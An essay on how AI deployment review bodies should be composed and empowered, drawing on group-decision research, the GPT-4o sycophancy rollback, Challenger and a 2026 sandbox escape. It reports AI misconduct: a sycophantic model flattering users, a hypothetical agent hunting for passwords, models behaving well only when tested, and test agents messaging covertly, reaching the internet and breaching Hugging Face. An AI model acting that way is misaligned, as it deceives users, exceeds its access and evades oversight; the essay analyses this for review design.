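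In a typical run, the ten best solvers averaged 87.1 working alone, and ten random ones averaged 85.6. But the random solvers did better as a team, averaging 94.53 over 50 runs, compared with 92.56 for the best ten. The best solvers tended to use similar numbers, so they got stuck in the same places. With teams of 20, the gap between the teams shrank to about one point.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on four main assumptions:

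- Every solver is competent, in that it never exchanges a solution for a worse one.
- The problem is hard, so no solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- The solvers are diverse: whenever a solution is not the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve on it.
- One solver has a better average score than any other.

Under these assumptions, for some pool and team sizes, a randomly drawn team will, with probability one, outperform a team of the best individuals from the pool.

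The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), replied that the theorem was wrong as stated, because it needed a further condition to rule out ties, and trivial once corrected. In her illustration, there are six kinds of solver, one for each face of a die, and number 1 is the best. A team chosen by 50 throws almost certainly includes all six kinds. The best 50 solvers from 10,000 throws are almost certainly all copies of number 1, which get stuck exactly where a single copy does. The random team wins because it contains the best solver and all the others. An employer can't hire 50 copies of the same applicant, so Thompson thinks the theorem has no bearing on hiring.

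She was equally critical of the simulation, which does not meet the theorem's assumptions. She attributed the random teams' success to their randomness rather than their diversity. When she built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the typical random team. She added that Hong and Page could just as well have called their measure "hostility" and concluded that companies should hire people who dislike each other.

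In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Kuehn called her criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, although he valued her point about randomness. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Singer argued that her test failed because of how she measured diversity. Grim, Singer and colleagues supported his argument in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) by building teams whose members had as many different numbers between them as possible. These teams clearly beat the random ones, which is good evidence that a wide range of methods, not chance, explains the result of the simulation. It doesn't answer the charge that the theorem is trivial, since a valid theorem can still be trivial.

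Grim and colleagues easily reproduced the simulation's result, with random teams winning on 97.6% of 1,000 sets of random values. But they found a more serious problem with applying the simulation, which is that when values are random, a solver that does well on one problem has no advantage on the next. The "best" solvers were just lucky, whereas real experts can use what they learned from last year's problem on this year's.

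To model that kind of skill, the researchers made neighbouring solutions similar in value by giving random values only to scattered points and drawing straight lines between them. Teams of top performers did slightly better than random teams once those points were more than about four places apart on average, scoring 0.760 against 0.756 at a spacing of six. Random teams came out ahead again when solvers could draw on a larger stock of methods, and they did better when all members made suggestions at once instead of taking turns. Top performers had more of an advantage in smaller teams. In many respects, teams that combined top performers with random members did better than either kind alone.

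Review bodies are small, which favours choosing the best people. It is less clear whether their knowledge carries over from one AI model to the next. Experience with one software agent should help with its successor, but perhaps not with a model that can do something no earlier model could. The result for combined teams is the most useful to a company, because it suggests keeping the insiders and adding a few people who search differently. However, in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski conclude from their own replication that these models of group problem solving can't reliably show whether or when diversity beats ability.

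A further difficulty for deployment review is that the theorem's assumptions can't all hold when there are only two options, as *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (Weymark, 2015) shows. Suppose the options are to release and to hold, and holding is right. The diversity assumption implies that some solver can move from release to hold, and the competence assumption implies that the same solver never moves from hold to release. That solver therefore always finds the right answer, which contradicts the assumption that the problem is hard.

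The theorem therefore does not support the claim that a mixed panel will vote more accurately on a yes-or-no question. It applies better to searching for ways a model could fail and for conditions that would make a release safer, where there are many possible answers and reviewers can improve on each other's.

Hong and Page's solvers also agree on what counts as a better solution. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* points out that models of diversity in science commonly assume that people with the same evidence place the same value on each option. Reviewers may value options differently. A public-health official and a product manager could both put the chance of a serious incident at 2% and disagree about whether 2% is acceptable. Averaging their estimates won't settle that disagreement, so somebody with authority has to set the limit before the panel meets.

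### Hidden profiles

A panel gains from its members' knowledge only if they share it. Suppose four reviewers all know the same three reassuring facts about a model, and each also knows two worrying facts that the others don't. Each reviewer counts three facts for release and two against, and leans towards approval. Together they know three for and eight against. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a problem whose best answer appears only when members pool facts that only one of them knows.

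Garold Stasser and William Titus tested such a problem in 1985. Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president, one of whom had more good qualities than the others. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose him. In other groups, the researchers divided up the information so that each member saw only a few of his good points. These groups still had all the facts between them, but fewer than a quarter chose him, and discussion mostly confirmed what members already believed.

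Arithmetic explains part of the failure. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, the chance that somebody mentions a given fact is 76% when all four know it and 30% when only one does. People also tend to trust a fact more when a colleague confirms it, which can't happen if only one person has read it.

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles in 2012. In a hidden profile, the facts needed to find the best answer are split among the group's members. Groups in this position were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. They talked far more about facts they all knew than about facts only one member knew. Groups that shared more of this unique information tended to make better decisions. Meeting by computer instead of face to face made no clear difference, so an outside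 reviewer would not necessarily have to attend in person.

These experiments are the strongest reason not to rely on appointing an outsider alone. A biosecurity specialist on a panel of engineers is valuable because she knows things they don't, but the discussion is most likely to leave those things out. The chair should ask her early what she knows that is not in the file, and the minutes should record her answer. Disagreement also helps. In the 2006 experiments by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups whose members began with different preferences solved more hidden profiles than groups that began in agreement, even when nobody had initially favoured the right answer.

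However, the researchers designed these problems so that the shared facts pointed to the wrong answer. In a real review, a specialist's private knowledge may support the same conclusion as the file. Nobody knows how many deployment reviews contain a hidden profile, and if few do, better pooling of information will change few decisions.

### Mixed teams in practice

Research suggests that diversity does not make a large difference to most teams. In 2024, Lukas Wallrich and colleagues pooled 2,638 results from 615 reports. Their study was a registered report, so a journal reviewed the plan before they knew the results, which gave them less freedom to pick a flattering analysis. They looked separately at demographic, job-related (such as profession and experience) and cognitive diversity. For each type, more diverse teams performed better on average, but the correlation was below 0.1.

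A correlation of 0.1 would mean that the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams would perform better about 53% of the time. The corresponding figure for structured interviews was 64%. The link was somewhat stronger for complex tasks and for work that required creativity, and deployment review fits both descriptions reasonably well. It was still modest, though, and most of the studies observed existing teams instead of assigning people to them, so other differences between the teams may explain some of it.

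This result should lower expectations for mixed membership, but it does not settle the question. The average covers sales teams, hospital wards and software projects, including many tasks that required no unusual skill. The analysis also did not include independence from the employer as a type of diversity, which may be the most important type for an AI review body.

Samuel Sommers's 2006 mock-jury experiment gives a better idea of how a mixed group might deliberate. Juries of six watched a summary of the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault. Some juries were all white, and others had four white and two Black members. The mixed juries talked for longer and exchanged a wider range of information. Black jurors accounted for only part of the difference, because white jurors also mentioned more facts and made fewer factual errors on mixed juries than on all-white ones.

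Something similar could happen on a review panel. Engineers who expect questions from an outsider may read the appendix more carefully and explain assumptions they would normally leave unstated. The outsider would then improve the review even if she never spotted a flaw herself.

Sommers's findings are about the quality of the discussion, not the accuracy of the verdict. White jurors on mixed juries were also more lenient towards the defendant before the discussion began. This is a change in caution, which may or may not have come with better discrimination between guilty and innocent defendants. The case also involved race directly, so the racial mix of the jury probably mattered more than it would in a dispute about server monitoring.

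Company boards are the closest of these groups to a review body in seniority, and researchers have studied women directors extensively. In 2015, Corinne Post and Kris Byron combined 140 studies and found that companies with more women directors had very slightly higher accounting profits, while the link with market performance was close to zero. The same year, Jan Luca Pletzer and colleagues pooled 20 studies covering 3,097 companies and found no statistically significant correlation (0.01) between the share of women on the board and financial performance.

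This evidence does not show that changing the sex ratio of a review body would, by itself, improve or harm safety decisions. Profit is a poor measure of whether a board prevented a disaster, and any one director has little influence on a large company's profits. Fairness may still be a good reason for a company to appoint more women, whatever the effect on profits.

### Outside members on AI review bodies

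In comments on an earlier version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, recommended that some members of the company's Safety Advisory Group come from outside OpenAI because it expected them to reduce blind spots. The 2025 version does not require outside members.

Page makes the same argument about consultants and about the visiting committees that inspect university departments. The visitors are probably no cleverer than the department's members, but they have not spent years looking at it in the same way. He also insists that the difference must be relevant to the task. A car company's engineers, however varied they are, would be bad at predicting which models customers will buy, though they would be good at predicting which of two designs will last longer. An AI company should therefore choose outsiders according to the dangers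 described in the file, such as a virologist for a model that can help with laboratory work or a hospital's security chief for an agent that repairs software.

Companies can bring in outsiders to different degrees. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, compares a board of employees with a separate legal body whose decisions can bind the company by contract. The separate body could also serve several companies, which would help it build experience. Management can disband an internal board, and its members have less protection if they say something unwelcome. A smaller step is to give an outside expert a temporary vote on one issue.

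A body that served several companies would have its own drawback. If it misunderstood a danger, it would repeat the error in every company's review, whereas separate panels might make different mistakes.

The most obvious problem with outside members is secrecy. The file for a dangerous model may explain how to get around its safeguards or which step of making a weapon it helps with most, and each additional reader could leak it. The file also contains trade secrets, which rules out anyone who works for a competitor. OpenAI's embedded assessors show that companies can give outsiders confidential material under contract, but the restrictions on those assessors show how much a company may want in return. A review body could let outside members read the file only on the company's premises and remove details irrelevant to the decision, but someone other than the product team would have to decide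 which details are irrelevant.

Outsiders can also slow decisions. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on what may appear on Facebook and Instagram, get at least eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting, according to Schuett and colleagues, though two days can be enough for a remote one. The ethics board of Axon, which makes police equipment, held only two official meetings a year. A company that releases several models a year could not keep to such a timetable. It would need outsiders on retainer who had agreed to set aside several days at short notice.

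People willing to do that, and able to understand the file, are scarce. Many of those who qualify have worked for an AI company, hope to, or depend on one for research funding. Paying them enough to take the job seriously creates another tie. Axon paid members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Few experts would risk their reputation to keep that income, but members of the Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure salaries. Schuett and colleagues think a company should not be able to remove members because of the substance of their decisions. A single nonrenewable term would offer similar protection because members would not have to worry about reappointment.

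The remaining drawback is the loss of technical depth. The formula for correlated errors gives a rough idea of how much depth a company can lose without making the panel less accurate. In the panel of six insiders, errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5, so the panel's typical error is 7.6 points. The table shows how this changes when two insiders are replaced by outsiders of different ability, whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with everyone else's. All six estimates count equally.

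| Outsiders' typical error (points) | Panel's typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| 10, the same as the insiders | 6.2 |
| 15 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 7.8 |

Outsiders whose errors are 50% larger than the insiders' still improve the panel, but outsiders whose errors are twice as large make it slightly worse. The numbers are invented, and a correlation of 0.1 is optimistically low for people who read the same file. If it were 0.3, a panel that included outsiders with a typical error of 15 points would be slightly worse than a panel of six insiders. A company should therefore be willing to give up some expertise for independence, but not a lot.

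The calculation also assumes that somebody averages the estimates. An outsider can contribute to that average without a seat on the panel. She could read the file and send the panel her written estimate and reasons before it meets, which would take a few days and cost little. A seat becomes worthwhile when the panel needs her to question the staff, hear what the others know and object to a weak condition before the vote.

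An outside reviewer will be at a disadvantage when the evidence is unfamiliar. An engineer who has worked with a model for months may notice that one of its answers is odd, even though it passed the test. An outsider who first saw the model last week would probably not notice anything odd about the same answer.

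## The case for experienced judgement

Defenders of experienced judgement want a review body to take that engineer's impression seriously, even if she can't yet explain it. No score sheet can list every danger of a new model in advance, but experienced people in a free discussion can decide which evidence matters after they have seen it. They can also spend an hour on one strange answer that worries them, when under a fixed agenda it might get two minutes or be left out.

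### How experts recognise a problem

Klein, who devised the premortem, has spent much of his career studying people who decide well without a formal method. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult fires they had fought. They found 156 points at which a commander could have done something else. There was evidence that the commander had compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of these points. At over 80%, the commander had recognised the situation as a familiar type and done what usually works.

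Klein (2008) calls this recognition-primed decision-making. A commander who recognises a situation knows which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what people normally do. He then imagines carrying out the usual action in this building. If it would work, he gives the order. If it would almost work, he adapts it, and if it wouldn't work, he considers the next most typical action. When events don't match his expectations, he reassesses the situation. Recognition is fast and intuitive, while the imagined rehearsal is slow and deliberate. Klein thinks recognition alone would be too risky because it sometimes suggests a bad option.

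A tester at an AI company might work similarly. Suppose she gives a software agent a task and its login fails. From experience with earlier agents, she expects it to report the error, but it starts searching the customer's files for another password. No test on the company's list covers this, yet she knows at once that something is wrong.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses couldn't say how. Researchers identified the cues they were using by asking them about particular babies. Some cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a checklist based on adult medicine would have misled the nurses.

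The firefighter study is weaker support for free discussion than it may seem. It relied on commanders' memories and recorded how they decided, but not how often a different choice would have been better. Commanders also had to act quickly, sometimes within seconds, whereas a review body usually has days or weeks. Klein and his co-authors cite two earlier studies in which training in analytical methods improved people's decisions when they had enough time, but not when they were rushed. A review body should therefore be more reluctant than a fire commander to act on the first workable option.

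### Are the biases real?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that researchers have greatly exaggerated how biased people are. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018), he defines the "bias bias" as a tendency to see systematic bias where there is only random error or no verifiable error.

One of Gigerenzer's examples is a 1978 study in which 39 students estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. They seemed to overestimate rare causes, such as botulism, and underestimate common ones, such as heart disease. Gigerenzer replies that researchers mistook noise, in the terms of the error equation, for bias. Random error alone can produce this pattern by pulling estimates of extreme values towards the middle. When researchers repeated the study and grouped the causes by estimated rather than actual deaths, the apparent bias reversed. Causes that people thought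 killed 10 to 100 Americans a year really killed about 50 to 500, which made it look as if people underestimated rare dangers.

An AI company could make the same mistake by telling worried employees that people always exaggerate rare dangers. Such claims can also serve the interests of the company making them. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Exxon quietly funded research that questioned jurors' mental abilities, then used the results to appeal against a $5.3 billion award.

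Gigerenzer argues more broadly that many biases are errors only by the standards of a simpler world. In *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024), he distinguishes calculable risk, as in roulette, from uncertainty, as in the introduction of a new product, where nobody can list everything that might happen. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found the standard theory of rational choice, thought it "ridiculous" to apply that theory where unforeseen events could happen. Under uncertainty, Gigerenzer recommends simple rules of thumb that suit the circumstances.

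Such simple rules can be more accurate than elaborate methods even when they are biased. In *The Behavioural Economics Guide 2016 (with an intro by Gerd Gigerenzer)*, Collins quotes Gigerenzer's view that "a certain amount of bias can assist in making better decisions". Suppose a detailed method of estimating risk has no bias but a variance of 25, while a simple rule has a bias of 2 points and a variance of 9. Mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, so it is 25 for the detailed method and 4 + 9 = 13 for the simple rule.

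This is a good argument against a 40-row score sheet but a weaker one for free discussion. The *Behavioral Economics Guide 2016* (2016) includes among Gigerenzer's examples the short decision trees that doctors use to decide whether to send a patient to a coronary care unit, and a decision tree is a fixed procedure. A review body that followed his advice might ask three well-chosen questions in a set order and stop at the first alarming answer.

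Gigerenzer also reports that a review of well over 1,000 studies found little evidence that violations of logical rules make people poorer, sicker or less happy. He accepts that this doesn't rule out such harms. The review mostly covered inconsistent choices and sensitivity to wording, which are not the main worries about deployment reviewers. The evidence for anchoring is stronger, and Kahneman and Klein note that researchers have found large effects in courtrooms and property sales.

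### When to trust intuition

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they began to compare their views. Kahneman had spent decades studying errors of intuition, and Klein had spent decades studying its successes. They agreed that intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold:

- The environment is regular, so that the cues people can observe have a stable relationship with what happens next.
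- People have had a good opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is both quick and clear.

The nurses met both conditions because infected babies show early signs and soon become visibly ill. Experts who make long-term political forecasts meet neither. In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, they did no better than people who simply read newspapers. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus among researchers that expertise in decisions exists only under these conditions.

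Confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. People often feel certain because the evidence fits together neatly, even if it is weak, and a wrong intuition feels like a right one. Expertise can also be uneven. For example, accountants who are good at checking unpaid bills may be much worse at detecting fraud. A reviewer who is excellent at finding bugs may carry her confidence over to a question about bioterrorism.

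The kinds of judgement used in deployment review differ widely in how well they meet Kahneman and Klein's criteria. The ratings below are rough because nobody appears to have measured reviewers' intuition on these tasks.

| Judgement | Regular environment? | Quick, clear feedback? | Trust in intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model is behaving oddly | Often, if it resembles earlier models | Yes, from further tests | Fairly high |
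| Testers will get past these safeguards | Partly | Yes, within days or weeks | Moderate |
| Users will come to rely on the model too much | Partly | Slow and hard to interpret | Low |
| The release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe | Unknown | Almost none | Very low |

The case for experienced judgement is strongest for spotting odd behaviour, because Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise an unusual case as a mark of real expertise. But recognising that a case is unusual is easier than knowing what it means. The tester who saw the agent hunting for passwords can be sure that its predecessors didn't do this, but not that it would do the same in a hospital.

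Estimates of catastrophe risk are a reviewer's least reliable judgements, and experience may even make them worse. Suppose a reviewer has approved 20 deployments, five of which were unsafe, and each unsafe one had a 1-in-20 chance of ending in a visible disaster. There is a 77% chance that he has seen no disaster, in which case he could easily mistake his luck for skill at judging danger.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself. An AI tester could have a milder version of this problem if a model behaves well whenever it detects that it is being tested, because she would trust it more after each reassuring session.

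A company cannot replace the reviewer's judgement with a formula, because it lacks the past cases needed to build a reliable one. Since neither is reliable, the company has reason to limit the damage a wrong estimate can do, for instance by releasing the model to a few customers first.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI companies rarely describe cases in which experts' impressions conflicted with formal tests. OpenAI did so after releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

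The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The ratings had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

Before launch, OpenAI ran safety tests and automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

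OpenAI also had experienced model designers talk to the new version at length, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few testers' impressions. It launched the update, mainly because users in the trial had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

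OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and announced changes to its process. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B test looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It would also announce even small updates and list their known limitations. A few days earlier, in a shorter account titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

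### What one failed launch can show

The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to let the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the vibe checks. The case shows that an unscored impression can contain information that a set of measurements lacks. The testers met Kahneman and Klein's conditions reasonably well, because they had worked with many versions of the model and were comparing this one with what they knew.

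The user trial was also less independent than it looked. Thumbs-up ratings had helped to train the update, and OpenAI also uses them, among other measures, to judge A/B tests. A model that had learned to please users was likely to do well in a trial that measured user approval. The testers were valuable partly because they were judging something other than user approval.

However, the people who overruled them were also using experienced judgement. OpenAI doesn't mention any rule that required a launch if the test results were good. Its staff weighed the tests against the impressions and made the wrong choice, which is the kind of decision that defenders of free judgement want to leave to experts.

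The case is also famous because the launch went wrong. If testers have the same feeling about many harmless updates, the feeling is a poor reason to stop one. OpenAI hasn't published how often that happens, but an invented example shows why it matters. The example counts cases instead of using percentages, as Gigerenzer recommends. In one study he cites, 21% of 160 gynaecologists could correctly work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer, and 87% could after learning to count cases this way.

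In a hypothetical set of 100 updates, 10 have a serious fault. Testers feel that something is off in 8 of the 10 faulty updates and 18 of the 90 sound ones, so 31% of the 26 updates they doubt are faulty. Of the 74 that feel fine, only 2, or about 3%, are faulty. A tester's doubt is therefore a very good reason to spend another week testing an update, but a weak reason to abandon it. If testers doubted 45 of the sound updates instead of 18, only 15% of the updates they doubted would be faulty.

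OpenAI's testers might be better or worse than this, and one launch isn't enough to tell. The case also doesn't show that their intuition would work for risks from biological weapons or cyberattacks. Sycophancy appears in ordinary conversation, where an experienced tester can notice it. It also became obvious within days, and OpenAI could withdraw the update.

### Recording hunches

Supporters of structured procedures reply that they never wanted to exclude intuition. Kahneman's interviewers in the Israeli Army still gave an overall impression of each recruit, but only after scoring separate traits. An impression is better informed when it is delayed until the evidence has been gathered, and the final decision can still depend on it.

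Testers should record any hunch about a model's behaviour before they see the scores. Otherwise, good results may persuade them that they imagined the problem. Each tester could compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which, then write down whether either feels wrong, how strongly, and which conversations gave that impression. Before the vote, staff would have to answer every strong doubt in writing, as they would a critic's objection.

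In the GPT-4o case, a tester might have written "something is off" beside three conversations in which the model praised a user's bad idea. A colleague who read them together might have recognised flattery and spent a day checking how often it happened. The company might still have launched the model, but with a better idea of how often it flattered users.

The form must accept doubts that nobody can explain, because requiring reasons at the outset would have silenced the neonatal nurses. But once researchers had identified the nurses' cues, they checked them with nurses at another hospital and built a training programme for newcomers. OpenAI's promise to add sycophancy tests is a similar step, because the tests would let the company measure something that testers had half noticed.

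Klein has reason to be sceptical of formal methods. He writes that decision aids based on ideal models of choice failed to improve decisions and that people in the field found them cumbersome. A review body could also find it cumbersome to fill in a form that asks for 30 impressions of every minor update. But Klein and a colleague also turned his account of intuition into a military planning procedure, and later research found that it saved time without making plans worse. Klein and Kahneman both endorse the premortem.

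The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. Defenders of experienced judgement are right that a company should listen to a doubt it cannot measure, but writing the doubt down makes it harder to lose and lets the company learn whose doubts to trust. A written record still cannot make executives act on a doubt. OpenAI went ahead with its launch even though it knew its testers had said that something felt wrong.

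## The case that authority and incentives matter more

Score sheets, critics and outside members are all meant to give a review body a more accurate picture of the risk. Some people think bad approvals usually have a different cause. In their view, somebody in the organisation generally has a good idea of the danger but can't stop the launch. The people who can stop it would lose out from a delay and bear little of the harm from launching, and they often depend on evidence from the team that wants to launch.

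### A good estimate and a bad approval

Suppose the chance that a deployment is unsafe is *p*. To the person deciding, a false approval costs *F* and a needless hold costs *H*. Holding is the better choice for that person when

p × F > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (H + F)

If a false approval harms the public 99 times as much as a needless hold, the public would want to stop any deployment that is more than 1% likely to be unsafe. If an executive bears all the harm from a needless hold but only a tenth of the harm from a false approval, it is in his own interest to stop only deployments that are more than about 9% likely to be unsafe. When everyone agrees that the risk is 5%, he would approve a deployment that the public would want stopped. A premortem wouldn't help, because his estimate of the risk is already right.

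For a panel like A or B in the earlier example, incentives mostly move the cut-off, while better reasoning improves discrimination. But incentives can weaken discrimination too, because a rushed team runs fewer tests. Few executives make this calculation consciously. Under pressure, they probably more often demand stronger proof of danger than of safety, as NASA's managers did before the Challenger launch in January 1986.

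### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints, but cold made the rubber stiff and slow to move into place.

The evening before the launch, with a freezing night forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, told NASA in a teleconference that they recommended against launching with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C). That was the seals' temperature on the coldest earlier launch, when more gas had blown past a seal than on any other flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, supported them.

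NASA's booster managers objected. One said the recommendation appalled him, but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Another asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went through their evidence again and stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. A senior vice-president told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then decided to recommend the launch, without giving the engineers a vote.

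Lund later told the presidential commission on the accident that in earlier reviews Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night it had to show that they weren't. Such a shift matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. If the data are compatible with any risk between 1% and 20%, nobody can prove that the launch is safe or that it is dangerous, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. An AI company can assign that burden beforehand with a rule that it holds deployment when a test is inconclusive.

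The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. On this account, incentives drove the decision. But poor analysis also weakened the engineers' case. They discussed the flights with seal damage, but nobody compared them with the flights that had none. One of the damaged flights had launched at 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to explain much. When the commission compared all the flights, it found heat damage on all four flights colder than 65°F and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. A routine requirement to plot every flight would have given Boisjoly a much better argument.

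### Normalised deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decision to launch back to 1981, when engineers first found heat damage to an O-ring. The design allowed for none, but they studied the damage, found reasons to think the joint would still hold, and flew again. When the next flights came back safely, engineers came to treat some damage as normal and compared later, worse damage with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and rejected the idea that NASA's managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

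On her account, the managers at the teleconference were following NASA's rules, including the requirement for numerical evidence, which the engineers couldn't supply that night. Money and schedules had already influenced what everyone regarded as an acceptable risk and a proper argument.

Moorhead, Ference and Neck argued in 1991 that the teleconference had most of the features of groupthink that Janis described. His description fits the four managers' private discussion better than the whole teleconference, in which 34 people in three places took part and the engineers objected openly.

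The explanations lead to different remedies. A company that fears groupthink would appoint a critic, but Thiokol already had at least two sincere critics. A company that accepts Vaughan's account would compare each result with the original safety standard and require someone to justify every change to that standard. If the trouble was Thiokol's need to please NASA, the company should have given the decision to people who were not responsible for winning the next contract. Normalised deviance worries AI developers who imitate their competitors as much as it worries rocket builders, because each new model's faults look small compared with those of the last model that launched without disaster.

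### Overruling the advisers on aducanumab

Decision-makers can overrule even a panel of independent experts. In November 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consulted an outside committee about aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped its two main trials early because they seemed likely to fail. A later analysis found that a high dose slowed patients' decline in one trial but not the other. The FDA asked the committee whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

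The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on different grounds, using a faster route that requires only an effect on something "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients (here, the removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's). The committee had not voted on whether removing amyloid met that standard, and three of its members resigned after the approval.

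A congressional investigation found at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen over about a year. They also worked together on the briefing document for the committee. An AI review body faces a similar problem when the product team writes the review file, because the team can choose what the reviewers see and which question they answer.

The officials who approved the drug had an argument too, since patients had few alternatives and the law allowed approval on this kind of evidence. Two later drugs that remove amyloid modestly slowed decline in their main trials. Those results make the officials' bet look more reasonable than it did in 2021, but they don't show that the officials handled the evidence well.

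Officials also overrule advisers to hold products back. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross found in 2019 that the FDA had disagreed with 22% of its committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and that it was stricter than the committee in about three-quarters of those cases. If the FDA had been unable to overrule its committees, it could not have held back many of those products.

### Three boards without power

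The AI industry's early outside boards had less protection than the FDA's committee. Google announced an eight-member council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019 and closed it on 4 April, before it had met. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google's decision shows how easily a company can close a board that exists only at its discretion. It isn't evidence about the quality of the council's judgement, because the council never reviewed a product.

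Axon's ethics board had more influence. In 2019, it advised against face recognition on police body cameras, and the company agreed. In spring 2022, it voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. The company paused the project after an outcry. Nine of the 12 board members resigned publicly, a form of pressure that can hurt a company but that each member can use only once.

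The New York Times reported in June 2024 an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model, but later acknowledged that some had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Better judgment or a better score sheet would have made no difference, because the board was not shown the tests before they ran.

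### Before the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented AI case is OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a computer environment that is supposed to have no internet connection, and had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Staff had to decide several times whether to let the tests continue, though this wasn't an ordinary deployment review because nobody was deciding whether to release a model.

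The dates in the table come from Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026), and an account by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. All three drew on OpenAI's own disclosures.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in separate tests are using an internal software store to exchange messages |
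| 26 May | Models have reached the internet, and an internal team has noticed |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to the tests but advise that stopping them is "not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which staff then repair |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face, then the public |

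OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight makes those signals look clearer than they were, as it did for Baron and Hershey's students. Staff who saw odd network traffic in June did not know that agents would attack another company in July. But they didn't need to predict an attack to see a reason to stop the tests, because the tests were safe only if the models could not reach the internet, and a team had known since May that they could reach it.

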